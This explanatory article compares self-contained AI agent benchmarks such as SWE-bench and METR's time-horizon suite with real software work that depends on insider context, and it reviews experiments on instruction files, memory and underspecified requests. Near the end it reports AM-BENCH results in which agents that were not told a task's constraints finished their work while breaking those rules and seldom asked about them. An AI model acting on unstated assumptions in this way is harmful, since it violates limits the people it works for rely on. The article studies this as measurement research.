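# Self-contained benchmark tasks and context-heavy real work

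## What a benchmark task includes and what it leaves out

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method that researchers use to compare AI systems. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to read files, run commands and act over many steps. Many of the best-known agent benchmarks come from software work, and most of their tasks are self-contained, meaning the instructions and accompanying files contain everything the agent needs. Ordinary work is often not self-contained, because people also rely on their knowledge of a project, their colleagues' earlier decisions and unwritten standards. This difference is one proposed reason why an agent with a high benchmark score can be less useful in a company than the score suggests.

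A single bug report shows the difference. A user of scikit-learn, an open-source machine learning library, noticed that one of its functions accepted a setting called "copy" but ignored it. The user reported this on GitHub, the website that hosts the project's repository (its code and the history of that code), and ended by asking whether they had missed something. Programmers call such a report an issue.

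The issue later became a task in the benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues presented in *SWE-bench* (2023). The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the repository from just before the fix. It edits the code, and a program then runs tests that the agent has never seen. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), passing the hidden test for this issue required the function to warn users that "copy" was being deprecated, and the warning had to match a particular text word for word. The issue mentions neither requirement, and OpenAI thought the test was nearly impossible for an agent to pass.

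The wording came from a discussion attached to the project's pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before the project merges it. The agent cannot read that discussion. A maintainer, who looks after the repository and decides which changes go in, may also remember earlier bugs in the same function, weigh whether the problem deserves attention this month, ask a colleague whether the odd behaviour was intentional, and answer reviewers' objections before the change is merged.

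The scikit-learn task is faulty, but other tasks in the same format have nothing missing. In an issue from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, the user shows one short expression that crashes a function, and the hidden test checks that the function now handles that expression. The issue gives enough information for someone unfamiliar with SymPy to work on the fix.

### From a merged pull request to a hidden test

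To build SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, since a contributor who edits the tests has probably written some for the fix. For each one, they ran the tests on the old code with only the new tests added, then again with the rest of the change applied. They kept the pull request if at least one test went from failing to passing and the software installed and ran without errors. That left 2,294 tasks, or roughly one pull request in forty.

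The grade depends on two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the human fix, so they check whether the reported problem is gone. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they catch damage to the rest of the software. An agent succeeds only if its edit passes both groups, and nobody reads the code as part of the grading.

The agent gets plenty of material. Jimenez and colleagues report that the average issue is 195 words long and the average repository has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, while the human fix touches about 33 lines on average. SWE-bench Verified is a subset that OpenAI had developers screen for faulty tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes its input as what a repository maintainer would see. OpenAI, which has since stopped evaluating models on the subset, describes the same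 input as the original issue text and the state of the repository before the fix. Epoch AI's description is fair about what is on the screen, but the agent starts without a maintainer's memory of how the files came to be that way.

Task selection also removes most of the work of deciding what to do about an issue, which is a large part of maintaining software. By the time an issue enters SWE-bench, someone in the project has decided that the problem is worth fixing and that changing the code is the right response, and someone has written a test for it. The benchmark excludes issues that maintainers declined, answered with an explanation, or argued over without result.

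### Context and the self-contained task

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, has defined the context that benchmark tasks leave out. An appendix footnote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as "information that experienced employees use to complete a task" that the task description does not spell out and most outside experts do not have. In the footnote's example, a maintainer fixing a bug can infer a likely cause from past bugs in the same package, find the faulty lines because they know the code well, and choose between a quick patch and a more thorough repair because they know the organisation's priorities.

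Under this definition, knowing Python well is not context, because any competent outsider knows it. A fact stated outright in the issue is not context either. A self-contained task is one that a competent outsider can complete using only its instructions and supplied files. Jimenez and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for puzzles that can be solved in a few lines of code. The SymPy task is self-contained in the wider sense, even though it comes with hundreds of thousands of lines of someone else's code.

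An outsider can recover some of a maintainer's context from the supplied files, given time. For example, a maintainer may know offhand which module handles text encoding, and an outsider can find out by reading the repository for an hour. The text of the scikit-learn warning could not be found in the frozen repository, because contributors agreed on it only later. An outsider would have to ask or guess, and an agent in a benchmark usually has nobody to ask.

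Real work can differ from a benchmark task in four ways that people tend to lump together:

- **Background knowledge** is what a worker has learned about how the code behaves and why it looks as it does.
- **Unstated requirements** are things the result must do that the person making the request never wrote down, like the warning about "copy".
- **Unwritten standards** concern the quality and form of the work, such as how much surrounding code a change may disturb. Maintainers sometimes reject code that passes every test for reasons of this sort.
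- **Other people and changing surroundings** include the colleague who can answer a question and the colleague who merges a conflicting edit halfway through the job.

Colleagues and changing surroundings belong here because colleagues know much of the context, and because changes in a project make old context wrong. Strictly, they fall outside METR's definition, since they are not information. Kwa and colleagues list further differences between their tasks and real ones, among them loose limits on resources and little penalty for a single mistake, and METR includes several such features in a list of 16 "messiness" factors. Some of those factors have nothing to do with context, since a job that one mistake can ruin may still come with complete instructions.

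A task's length, difficulty and realism don't determine how much context it needs. One task in METR's suite is to write custom graphics-processor code that makes a trade-testing program run 30 times faster without changing what it does. This takes a skilled human about eight hours but requires no private knowledge of the firm or the program's history. SWE-bench issues are realistic in the sense that users wrote them about software they were using, yet many are self-contained. Conversely, a one-line change can depend on knowing that an important customer relies on the old behaviour.

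A 2023 experiment by Jimenez and colleagues helps to separate difficulty from missing information. Claude 2, the best model they tested, resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks when a search tool picked the files for it to read. It resolved 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the human fix had changed, and 5.9% when they cut those files down to the edited lines with 15 lines on either side. Some of the remaining failures came from tasks that no outsider could have passed, but most must have occurred because models of that generation were weak programmers, even with the relevant code in front of them. Today's models are far stronger, which makes missing context a more plausible explanation for the failures that remain.

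Kwa and colleagues observe that new employees take around a month to complete their induction and start producing value, so an AI that could manage month-long tasks might acquire context much as a new employee does. This would only work if the AI could get the context from documents, message archives or colleagues who reply.

### Why benchmark makers take context out

Benchmark makers deliberately remove context, for good reasons. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR updates as it measures new models, the tasks are self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both the agents and the humans who attempt them. METR measures how long a task takes humans by paying skilled outside contractors to do it against the clock, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The original study drew on more than 800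 such attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and Kwa and colleagues confirmed that a human had completed every task at least once from the instructions provided. If the tasks had required private knowledge, many contractors would have failed, and the others' times would have reflected how long they spent looking for it.

A program also has to grade the result. Jimenez and colleagues write that a task must be too hard for current models but easy to check. Automatic scoring restricts the form a solution can take, and Kwa and colleagues concede that it tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for sensible value judgements. Unwritten standards are especially hard to include, because somebody must write a standard down before a program can test for it.

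Runs must also be repeatable. METR runs an agent six independent times on each task, for about a thousand runs per evaluation, and models released a year apart must be tested on the same problem from the same starting point. A live repository would have changed in that time, and a colleague asked the same question six times would give different answers or stop answering.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical grading favours cut-and-dried tasks over the messiness of real work. METR accepts the direction of that criticism. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, it says it expects all benchmarks to be easier than real tasks in the same field, because a task that is easy to run and score is also easy to train on by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and an automatic signal rewards success. METR does not know how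 big the gap is, or whether it is a constant factor or a difference in the rate of progress. A constant factor would mean that ability on real work follows benchmark ability after a delay, while a difference in rates would widen the gap over time.

### The time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure based on self-contained tasks. It is the time humans take to complete tasks on which a fitted curve predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, 50% by default. It does not measure how long the agent works.

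The version of the suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, each of which, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, consists of a set of instructions, a field for the answer and a scorer. METR takes the human time for a task from the geometric mean of the successful human attempts, and falls back on an expert's figure for the 29% of tasks without usable attempts. It then fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures:

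p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the agent's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. Because the logarithms are base 2, the bracket is measured in doublings of task length.

An agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, which METR gives as roughly the average on its original suite, has about a 35% chance of completing a two-hour task. The task is one doubling longer than the horizon, so the bracket is −1 and p is σ(−0.6). Solving the same formula for task length gives the 80% horizon. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and 60 minutes halved 2.31 times is about 12 minutes.

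| Human time for the task | Predicted success (h = 60 minutes, β = 0.6) |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The fivefold drop from the 50% to the 80% horizon is typical: Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. (METR sometimes writes the formula with natural logarithms, and the same curve then has a β of about 0.87.)

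The smooth decline in the table is an idealisation. When Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, they found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one of them may be far from 50%. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

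The quantity t matters for context because it measures how long a task takes an outsider. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours, and it warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's ordinary work. The formula has no term for context, so a horizon can grow from minutes to days without showing how well agents handle tasks that depend on things only insiders know.

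The measure also has too few long tasks. METR (2026) noted in March that its suite had about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours. Near the top of that range, a few tasks can change the result substantially. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, fell from about 12 hours to just over 7 when METR left out the tasks it had made public. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice to its results page saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite.

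That notice concerns the suite of January 2026, and METR has since published a newer one. The report on it, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays coverage by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The models may have lacked judgement or an insider's knowledge of which evaluations METR needs, and such a score cannot show which.

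## Knowledge that comes from working on the same codebase

Someone who has maintained a program for years knows things about it that are not in its files. They know where faults usually lie. When a chart comes out wrong, they may skip the charting code and open the script that prepares the data, because that script caused the last three wrong charts. They also know the reasons behind the design, for instance that a function makes an apparently wasteful copy of its input because another team's code needs the original unchanged. And they remember which alternatives the team tried or argued about and then dropped.

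Old issues and commit messages record past bugs, and code comments or pull request discussions sometimes preserve the reasons for a design. Rejected options leave the least evidence, because unmerged code is usually missing from the repository. An agent may read every file and still propose, with good arguments, a change that the team abandoned two years earlier.

### Naur's argument that programmers cannot write it all down

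In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, and that the code and documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense that a person who has the theory of something can do it and can also explain it, answer questions about it and defend it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain which part of the world each piece of code deals with, justify how it is written, and say how the program should change to meet a new request.

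Naur argued that documentation cannot carry all of this knowledge. To fit a new feature in well, a programmer has to notice that it resembles something the program already does. Naur held that no set of criteria captures such resemblances, just as written criteria don't let a reader recognise a face or a tune. He also used Ryle's argument that if intelligent action always meant following rules, people would need further rules for applying those rules, and so on without end.

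Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The group that wrote it passed it to a second group, which wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language. The second group had the code, full documentation with long discussions of the design, and the first group's advice. Still, in several of its proposals it ignored facilities described at length in the documentation and relied on patches that would have spoiled the design. The first group saw the trouble at once and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without that advice, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it ineffective. Naur concluded that newcomers must work alongside people who already have the theory, and that nobody can rebuild it from documentation alone.

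The compiler story is striking because the second group lacked so little, but it is only one case, and that group may have been less skilled or more hurried. Naur's general claim is also hard to refute. If outsiders with good documentation fail, he can say they lacked the theory, and if they succeed, he can say the task did not require it. Researchers can, however, measure how much worse competent outsiders do than maintainers on the same job, and how much written material narrows the gap.

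### METR's pull-request experiment

In an appendix to their time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues compared outsiders with maintainers on five recent issues from an internal METR repository. The issues were real work that staff had needed to do and that the models could not have seen in training. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so they split it, making six tasks. Maintainers recorded how long each fix took them. Outside contractors attempted some of the tasks, and agents using three models from 2024 attempted all six. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and the newer version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

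Maintainers graded each solution without hidden tests, as if reviewing a pull request. They gave 0 if the change was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, 0.75 if they had quibbles but could merge it anyway, and 1 if it was ready to merge. Kwa and colleagues also tried contractors as graders and found them much less consistent, with correlations of 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for maintainers. Knowing the codebase evidently helps people both write changes and judge them.

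| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (grade) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1.0) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 1 | 235 min | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 min | 69 min (1.0) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

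The agents' grades are averages over 5 to 12 attempts, and the contractor on the second part of Issue 9 worked on a slightly different version.

Issue 1 contains little besides an error message. A step in a data pipeline had failed because the path for saving a chart did not exist. The maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and the contractor in 81, and both fixes were ready to merge.

Issue 8 is shorter still, with a title about reweighting in bootstrapping and one sentence reporting that the program's "hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs". Bootstrapping estimates the uncertainty of a result by recalculating it on many random resamples of the data. A maintainer would already know which weights the rest of the analysis uses and why the resampling should use them too, but a contractor has to work this out from the code. The maintainer took 20 minutes, while the contractor took 113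 and submitted a fix that still needed changes. Every attempt by an agent scored 0.

On the four tasks with times for both groups, contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The differences were 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes, about the same whether the maintainer had taken 5 minutes or 20. This looks more like a one-time delay of around 80 minutes for newcomers than a fixed multiplier. If so, a contractor would have needed only about a third more time than the maintainer on the 235-minute task. But a long task may require a newcomer to learn more of the code, and four pairs of times are too few to be sure.

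Some of the extra time had causes other than missing context in METR's sense. Contractors got stuck on what DVC is (a widely used tool for managing data and pipelines) and what bootstrapping means, both of which many outside experts know. Kwa and colleagues also watched recordings of 50 contractor attempts on their regular tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. When the maintainer's fix takes five minutes, this kind of overhead greatly increases the ratio of contractor time to maintainer time.

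The agents' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. For example, o1 had a time horizon of about 39 minutes. With a β of 0.6, the time-horizon formula predicts that o1's average success rate on the four tasks will be 80% using the maintainers' times and 33% using the contractors' times. Its average grade on those tasks was 0.43, which is much closer to the second prediction, although a grade is not quite a success rate.

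This is to be expected, because METR's horizons are already in contractors' minutes and an agent, like a contractor, starts with no history in the project. Despite the agreement, agents and contractors may struggle with different things. Kwa and colleagues observed that contractors often lacked knowledge of tools and techniques, whereas the models had that knowledge and seemed to struggle with the wider context of a working codebase. Issue 11, which required simple comments in ten Python files, was the easiest task for maintainers, but agents never completed it in about thirty attempts. o1's average of 0.43 comes from two high grades and two zeros, a pattern that neither set of times predicts.

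Five issues are enough to show that the gap between maintainers and outsiders can be large, but not to establish its usual size. All five came from one repository, each contractor time appears to come from a single attempt, and three of the four tasks with such times took the maintainer only five minutes. The contractor on Issue 8 never produced a fix that METR could merge, so METR's usual rule of counting only successful attempts would exclude that time. The agents' grades are out of date because current models are far stronger, but the human times are still relevant to interpreting any later model's time horizon.

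### Whose minutes a time horizon counts

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6. Issue 1 takes a maintainer 5 minutes, which is 3.58 doublings shorter than the horizon, so the formula gives the agent about a 90% chance of success. The same issue in the same code takes a contractor 81 minutes, which is 0.43 doublings longer than the horizon, so using the contractor's time lowers the same agent's predicted chance to 44%.

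METR's method predicts 44% because it calibrates horizons on outsiders' times. A maintainer who reasons that the fix is a five-minute job, and that the agent can do hour-long jobs, will expect too much. METR's maintainers also spent an average of 3.5 minutes grading each submission, so delegating a five-minute fix saves very little time when the agent succeeds and loses time when it fails. Familiarity with the code is therefore one possible explanation for the slowdown that METR found in a trial with experienced developers.

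SWE-bench Verified has task times of a different kind. Its annotators estimated how long a fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Such an engineer has already paid much of a contractor's entry cost but has none of a maintainer's years with the project. (Kwa and colleagues at one point call the estimates high-context maintainer time, which overstates it.)

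To check the estimates, Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt six of the tasks. Four fixes that annotators had put at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean is about 33 minutes, compared with the 4 minutes that METR assigned to tasks in that band. The other two tasks, which annotators had put at one to four hours, took between two and three hours. A few hours of familiarity with the code seem to matter a great deal for short fixes and hardly at all for long ones. This fits the idea that newcomers need some initial time to learn a codebase, however long the task, though the sample is again tiny.

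The way task times are measured can also distort a trend. If the times for easy tasks are too short, weak models appear weaker than they are, and later progress appears faster than it was. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of under a minute on SWE-bench Verified and over six minutes on METR's own tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes, respectively. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified seemed to double about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the annotators' time estimates are part of the reason.

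### Handing over a single fact

If missing context is missing information, supplying it should help. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 tasks that depend on private conventions. In one task, an agent must calculate the cost of a product assembled from many parts. A 12% overhead compounds at each level of assembly, a part with no listed price counts as zero, and a part that contains itself gets a cost of −1. An agent could not work out this exact combination of rules through skill alone.

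The instruction mentions only an established in-house specification and tells the agent to follow common conventions if it finds none. Every agent gets an identical instruction, but in one condition it also gets a short document that sets out the conventions. Programs then check the answers. The design differs from an ordinary vague request, where a sensible guess may be right.

Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, passed 51 of 75 attempts (68%) with the document and none of 75 without it. On the costing task, Tian and colleagues also tried a document of nearly the same length and form that contained three plausible but wrong values. The agent failed all five attempts with that document and passed all five with the correct one, so the content made the difference. On a task about indexing publications, a shortened version of about 1,100 bytes worked as well as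 the full document of about 4,400.

The 0% result is close to inevitable, since the researchers designed the tasks so that nobody could pass without the conventions. The 24 failures with the document are more informative, because the agent had the information and still failed. It failed every attempt on three of the tasks.

A second agent, Qwen3.6-Plus running in a program called OpenCode, passed only 17 of 75 attempts with the document. For two of the tasks it had never solved, Tian and colleagues pasted the document and the data into an ordinary conversation, asked the model to restate the conventions, and then asked for the answer. Qwen got both right in all 20 conversations. It could understand the conventions and do the calculation, so its failures as an agent, which could easily be mistaken for missing knowledge, probably came from trouble finding the files, using the tools or producing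 the required format.

Naur could accept all of this, because a 12% overhead is a fact, and he never denied that people can write facts down. A working manual is closer to what he had in mind. Tian and colleagues cite results from τ²-bench, a benchmark for conversational agents, in which a manual of telecom procedures raised the success rate of GPT-4.1 from 34% to 52% and that of o4-mini from 42% to 59%. Despite these large gains, the agents still failed four or five tasks in ten with the manual.

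### Instruction files for a whole repository

Many software teams already write instructions for agents, usually in a text file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that a coding agent reads when it starts a job. The file may describe the repository's layout, the commands for building and testing the software, and the project's conventions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source repositories that contain such a file.

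They ran four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written such files. Each agent worked without a file, with the developers' file, and with a file generated by a model using the method the agent's makers recommend. They also tested generated files on 300 SWE-bench tasks.

The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered it by 2% on the new tasks and 0.5% on SWE-bench, and neither change was significant. Both kinds of file clearly made runs more expensive, by 20–23% for generated files and up to 19% for developers' files, because agents explored more and ran more tests.

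The agents followed the instructions. They used a package manager called uv 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it, and almost never when it did not. Descriptions of the repository's layout did not noticeably reduce the number of steps agents took to reach a file that the real fix had changed, presumably because they could already find what they needed by searching the code.

These findings make it unlikely that a general description of the repository is what agents lack. They are weaker evidence about missing context in ordinary work, because Gloaguen and colleagues made their tasks self-contained. Many of the original issues were too vague to test, so a model rewrote them as detailed specifications of the expected behaviour, and the researchers checked that each one was sufficient to solve the task. A file of project knowledge can add little to such specifications, except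 on matters that the tests do not measure.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with newer models on 17 tasks from three Python repositories. The prompts were the original pull-request descriptions. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 each worked with no project file, with the whole file in the prompt, or with a set of wiki pages they could consult.

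| Agent | No file | Whole file in the prompt | Wiki pages on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (15 tasks) | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex (17 tasks) | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and the experiment was likely to miss all but very large effects. Khatri estimated by simulation that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 percentage points, and that detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks.

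Khatri then examined failures in which an agent missed only one to four tests, and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge. Two of the cases seem to support this. In one, an agent built an entire optimisation step but introduced a bug. In the other, an agent knew a rule from reading the code but connected the check wrongly.

A third case is less clear. The task required software to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a request had failed. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice. But both designs are common, and a maintainer might know from earlier decisions which one to use in the project. Adding the real AGENTS.md never turned this failure into a pass for Codex, so the file did not supply what was missing. Khatri leaves open whether a sentence written for the purpose would have.

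One of the files, the AGENTS.md of a compiler project called opshin, did contain a warning that an insider would know to give: the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the warning and 2.4 times with it, and its average running time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. The comparison involves only five tasks, so the difference could be due to chance, and the pass rate did not improve. Still, it is a plausible example of how written context can help an agent avoid a mistake that wastes time without affecting correctness.

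According to Khatri, runs in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) took less time and produced fewer output tokens when the file was present. Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs. The effect probably depends on the file's instructions, which can save work by warning the agent about slow tests or add work by telling it to test everything.

### Letting an agent remember earlier work

An instruction file contains what developers thought was worth writing down. Memory systems instead save material from an agent's earlier tasks and retrieve it for later ones. This is closer to Naur's view that people come to understand a program by working on it.

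For *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected earlier pull requests for each of several hundred SWE-bench tasks and judged how relevant each pull request was. In their experiments, an agent (Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash) first works through the earlier tasks in chronological order while a memory system takes notes. The researchers then freeze the notes and give the agent the main task.

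With free access to the web, the agent solved 93% of the 344 main tasks without any memory, because it often found the original fix online. The researchers had to block search engines and code-hosting sites, after which it solved 73%. They then concentrated on 133 tasks that the agent had usually failed.

In fresh runs without memory, the agent solved 35.3% of these. With notes from A-Mem, one of the memory systems, it solved 40.4% when all the earlier tasks were relevant, 38.1% when the history also included irrelevant ones, and 41.6% with a longer history of up to 35 tasks. Run-to-run variation was about two to four points, so the gains are modest. With relevant history, the agent gained 11.4 points by solving tasks it would otherwise have failed, but lost 6.3 points by failing tasks it would otherwise have solved.

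The gains came mainly from finding the right place within a file and making the right edit there. That resembles a maintainer's sense of where faults lie, and it suggests that missing information caused some of the original failures. The losses came mostly from agents that reused an old solution without checking whether it suited the new problem. The second compiler group in Naur's example failed in a similar way. It had the relevant material but could not see how it applied to the change it wanted to make.

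Chen and colleagues also tried giving the agent the complete transcripts of its earlier work. The agent did not solve clearly more tasks than it did with A-Mem's notes, but its average number of steps fell from 185 to between 113 and 142. However, it read between 16 and 33 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per task, compared with 6 to 7 million with A-Mem. The researchers think that the transcripts preserve details of how the agent worked that summaries tend to drop.

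*VibeMemBench* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Alibaba and the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, tests memory under more favourable conditions. The researchers selected its 111 tasks because a record of earlier work in the same repository had improved a reference model's results on each one. They then gave the same records to five other models. One did no better, and the other four gained between 1.1 and 4.5 percentage points, but all five confidence intervals included zero. Irrelevant text produced no gain, so any benefit came from the records' content.

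The models failed in 20% to 43% of attempts even when given a record that had already helped another model. Those failures cannot be explained by a lack of the information in that record, though the models may have lacked other information. Finding the right record is also difficult. When four existing memory systems had to build and search their own stores, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system did no better than the same model without memory.

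A record of failed attempts is the closest thing in this research to a maintainer's memory of rejected options. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), agents retried real Python bugs they had failed to fix, with or without a record of what went wrong. Across 181 failures on 52 bugs, every form of record was associated with a slightly higher pass rate, but no improvement was significant after statistical correction. A lesson the model wrote for itself did no better than the plain transcript. Knowing that one approach failed seems to help an agent little if it cannot find a better one.

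*Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. An agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 did better on SWE-bench Verified when it could consult a repository's past commits (the changes its developers had saved), and better still when a model had first put those commits into a uniform format. The source of the memory may matter, since commits record what the project's own developers decided to keep, whereas the less successful systems mostly stored an agent's attempts. None of these experiments tried the arrangement Naur recommended, in which the newcomer works beside someone who already understands the program and can say when an old solution does not apply.

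## Requests that leave requirements unstated

A request is underspecified when it omits something needed to judge whether the result is right. The missing detail may be in the files, known only to the requester, or something nobody has thought about yet, so an agent that knows the codebase well may still lack it.

### Search, ask or assume

Suppose a product manager writes to an agent: "Let people delete their account from the settings page." The manager does not say how the site confirms risky actions, what should happen to a customer's old invoices, or what text the button should have.

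The agent can learn from the repository how to confirm the deletion. If the settings page already requires a password to change an email address, the agent can find that code and follow the same pattern. It should search rather than ask the manager, because asking would only waste the manager's time.

The agent can't tell from the repository what to do with the invoices. The company may have to keep them for tax purposes, or it may have promised customers that it would erase everything. Erased invoices may be gone for good, so the agent should ask the manager before it writes that part, even if the manager has to ask a lawyer.

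"Delete account" and "Delete my account" are equally good labels for the button. The agent should pick one and mention the choice in its summary so that the manager can easily change it. Strictly speaking, leaving the label unstated does not make the request underspecified, since the manager would accept any sensible wording.

How an agent should handle an unstated requirement also depends on the context of the task. If the repository contains the company's retention policy, the agent can look up the rule for invoices. If another team's script finds the button by its text, the agent can't choose the wording freely. If nobody is available to answer questions, the agent can build the page and leave the deletion step switched off.

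### Removing information from a fixed task

To measure the effect of an omission, researchers have to hold the task fixed and change only what the agent knows. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks, each written in one complete version and six underspecified ones. The underspecified versions make one of three things either ambiguous or missing: the goal (what to produce), the context (which inputs and sources to use, a narrower sense than METR's) or the constraints (what the agent must not do). In a task about counting the lines in a file, for example, the version with an ambiguous goal asks for a suitable summary, while the version with a missing goal names the file but doesn't say what to produce.

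Five models from 2026 attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its input. Nobody answered the agents' questions. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the original task and obeyed all the original constraints, including any that the request omitted.

| Version of the request | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Success | Estimated success with answers |
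|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Average success fell from 76.5% with complete requests to just under 20% across the six underspecified versions. How agents failed depended on what was omitted. When the goal was unclear, they mostly did not finish. When the context was unclear, they also used about 67,000 more tokens per run than with a complete request, perhaps because they were comparing possible sources. The five-minute time limit may have cut some of those searches short. Agents that weren't given the constraints finished as often as they did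 with complete requests, but broke the rules.

The 0% for missing constraints is close to inevitable, like the 0% in Tian and colleagues' experiment with private conventions. The scoring for missing goals is also harsh, because stopping to ask a sensible question counted as a failure.

The last column of the table tries to correct for this. For each run, Huang and colleagues calculated

J_clar = (1 − C) × J + C × F

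where J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if not, C is 1 if the agent asked for clarification and 0 if not, and F is the same agent's average success on the complete version. In effect, they assumed that anyone who asked would get all the missing information back. That is generous, and still no underspecified version rises above 37%, because agents usually did not ask.

Agents asked least often about missing constraints, the omission that did the most damage. All runs with missing constraints had failed, so a gain of 3.2 points means that agents asked in at most about 4% of them, if their success rate on complete requests was near the average. An agent that does not know a rule exists has little reason to ask about it. A new employee has the same difficulty, but can at least guess that there are rules about, say, customer data.

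Model rankings changed too. The two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, did best on complete requests and worst on the underspecified ones.

| Model | Average success on the six underspecified versions |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.6% |

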